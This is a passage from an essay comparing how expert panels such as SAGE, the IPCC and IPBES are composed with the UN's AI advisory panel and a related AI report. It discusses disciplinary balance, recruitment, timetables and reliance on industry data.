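SAGE may not have been the right place to fix this. Its job was to give scientific advice, and ministers were supposed to weigh that advice against everything else. SAGE's minutes and papers also became public during 2020, so outsiders could criticize its models in detail, but they had no comparable papers from the Treasury. Epidemiology may have seemed more dominant than it was partly because it was the advice that people could read.

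The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its report on political decision-making in November 2025. Hallett (2025), *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report*, includes 19 recommendations, a few of them about expert advice. According to the Inquiry's summary, reposted by the local website East Devon Watch as *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the government should recruit potential SAGE members openly, so that ministers can draw on a wide range of expertise. It should also be as transparent about other technical advice as it is about scientific advice. The UK government's response lists separate recommendations for a register of experts, the publication of technical advice and support for people who serve on advisory groups.

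Open recruitment could bring more fields into SAGE, whereas publishing technical advice could leave economists outside it but make their advice easier to compare with the epidemiologists'. Publication would answer the complaint about hidden trade-offs more directly. In its first report, in 2024, the Inquiry had gone further towards combining fields by proposing an independent body with both scientific and socio-economic expertise to advise on civil emergencies, according to the BBC.

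The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is investigating the economic response separately. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) announces four weeks of hearings on the subject, and the Inquiry's last report is due by summer 2027. The UK government says it has changed its guidance so that the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland can observe SAGE from the start of an emergency. Chief medical and veterinary officers will also be invited when the emergency concerns health. These changes add nations and health officials, but not economists or sociologists. Nobody will know how well they work until SAGE deals with another large emergency.

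### What AI panels could copy

The easiest lesson to apply is to keep records of experts' fields. IPBES had a rule on disciplinary balance for years without the data to check it. The UN could publish the fields of the people who apply to its panel and of the 40 it appoints, as it already reports how many countries they come from. The Umeå critics want the UN Panel to explain how it chooses its topics, and figures on applicants would help explain how the UN chooses the panel's members.

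Both AI bodies have an advantage over IPBES, because one person (the Secretary-General for the UN Panel, the Chair for the Report's writers) can look at the whole group and correct any imbalance. Only the Report's Expert Advisory Panel shares IPBES's problem, because countries nominate its members separately.

Open recruitment alone seems less promising. The UN Panel had an open call, and 31 of its 40 members still came from computing fields. A shortage of candidates is not a convincing explanation. Even if only one in 20 of the more than 2,600 applicants had come from outside computing, the selectors would have had about 130 people for 40 seats. Some of them would have been unsuitable, and the selectors also had to balance regions and genders. But IPBES's selectors had a much harder task, with about 100 people from other fields for 153 places.

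A more useful idea from the IPCC is to give other fields control of part of the report. The AI panels are too small for three working groups with separate volumes, but the Report could have an economist lead the chapter that includes labour markets. The UN Panel's working groups have facilitators, who could come from the relevant field, although they currently have no extra say. IPBES's assessment of values suggests that a panel could attract other specialists by choosing a subject that clearly needs them, such as a thematic brief on AI and jobs. The UN Panel's members serve until 2029, so most of the economists would have to contribute from outside.

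AI panels could also follow the British model of leaving economic advice to another body, as long as that body publishes its advice. This would suit the Report now that its scope is narrower, but somebody would then have to combine the two sets of advice. Economists and machine learning researchers could make different assumptions about how capable AI will become, and a minister reading two reports might not notice. The EU runs the same risk by having a technical panel beside a broader Advisory Forum.

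### Where the comparison breaks down

AI panels have far less time than climate and biodiversity panels. Oweke notes that the IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports and IPBES about three, whereas the UN Panel has to report every year. The UN Panel's thematic briefs are quicker still and undergo less scientific scrutiny. IPBES has recently tried faster assessments, with one round of outside review instead of several. Stott and colleagues found that the shorter timetable leaves little room to fix problems in the author teams and may limit how far the authors can combine different disciplines. They call these findings preliminary because the fast assessments were still under way, but yearly AI reports always have a short timetable.

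IPBES's procedure for filling gaps would therefore work badly for AI panels. By the time governments had answered a second call for names, the panel would have written much of the report. A register of experts, like the one the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended, fits a yearly timetable better, because the panel could compile it in advance. The register would help most if it included labour economists and liability lawyers whom the current members don't know.

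Team size also matters. IPBES's expert panel mostly oversees other people's work, and the author group for a single assessment can have 80 to 150 people. If the expert panel lacks an economist, the author group can still include several. The UN Panel's 40 members write their report themselves, so a field missing from the panel is more likely to be missing from the text. Having two people from outside computing in each of the seven working groups would take 14 such members, and the panel has nine. Finding five more would be difficult without upsetting the balance of regions or genders.

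Governments approve the summaries of IPCC and IPBES reports line by line, and Stott and colleagues heard that these sessions are becoming longer and more adversarial at IPBES. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in February 2026 delegates disagreed about human rights, the consent of Indigenous peoples, trade-distorting subsidies and how much responsibility businesses should bear for harming nature. Some disputes were about natural science, but most of these subjects belong to law, economics or politics, so experts from those fields may lose more of their text in negotiations than ecologists do. No government has to approve what the AI panels write about liability or workers' rights, so an extra lawyer or economist might have more effect on an AI panel than at IPBES.

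The lack of independent evidence is a bigger obstacle for AI panels. The IPCC and IPBES mostly assess research by universities and public bodies, whereas AI panels depend on developers for much of what they know about the newest systems. Oweke adds that because industry funds so much AI research, the field favours commercial uses over the study of AI's effects on society. A sociologist who joined the UN Panel might therefore find few good studies to cite, just as IPBES's assessment of social change had to rely on a literature dominated by natural scientists. The missing studies may also need data that only companies hold, such as records of how millions of people use a chatbot. A panel can report that this evidence is missing, but its members can't collect it in time for the next report, whatever their fields.
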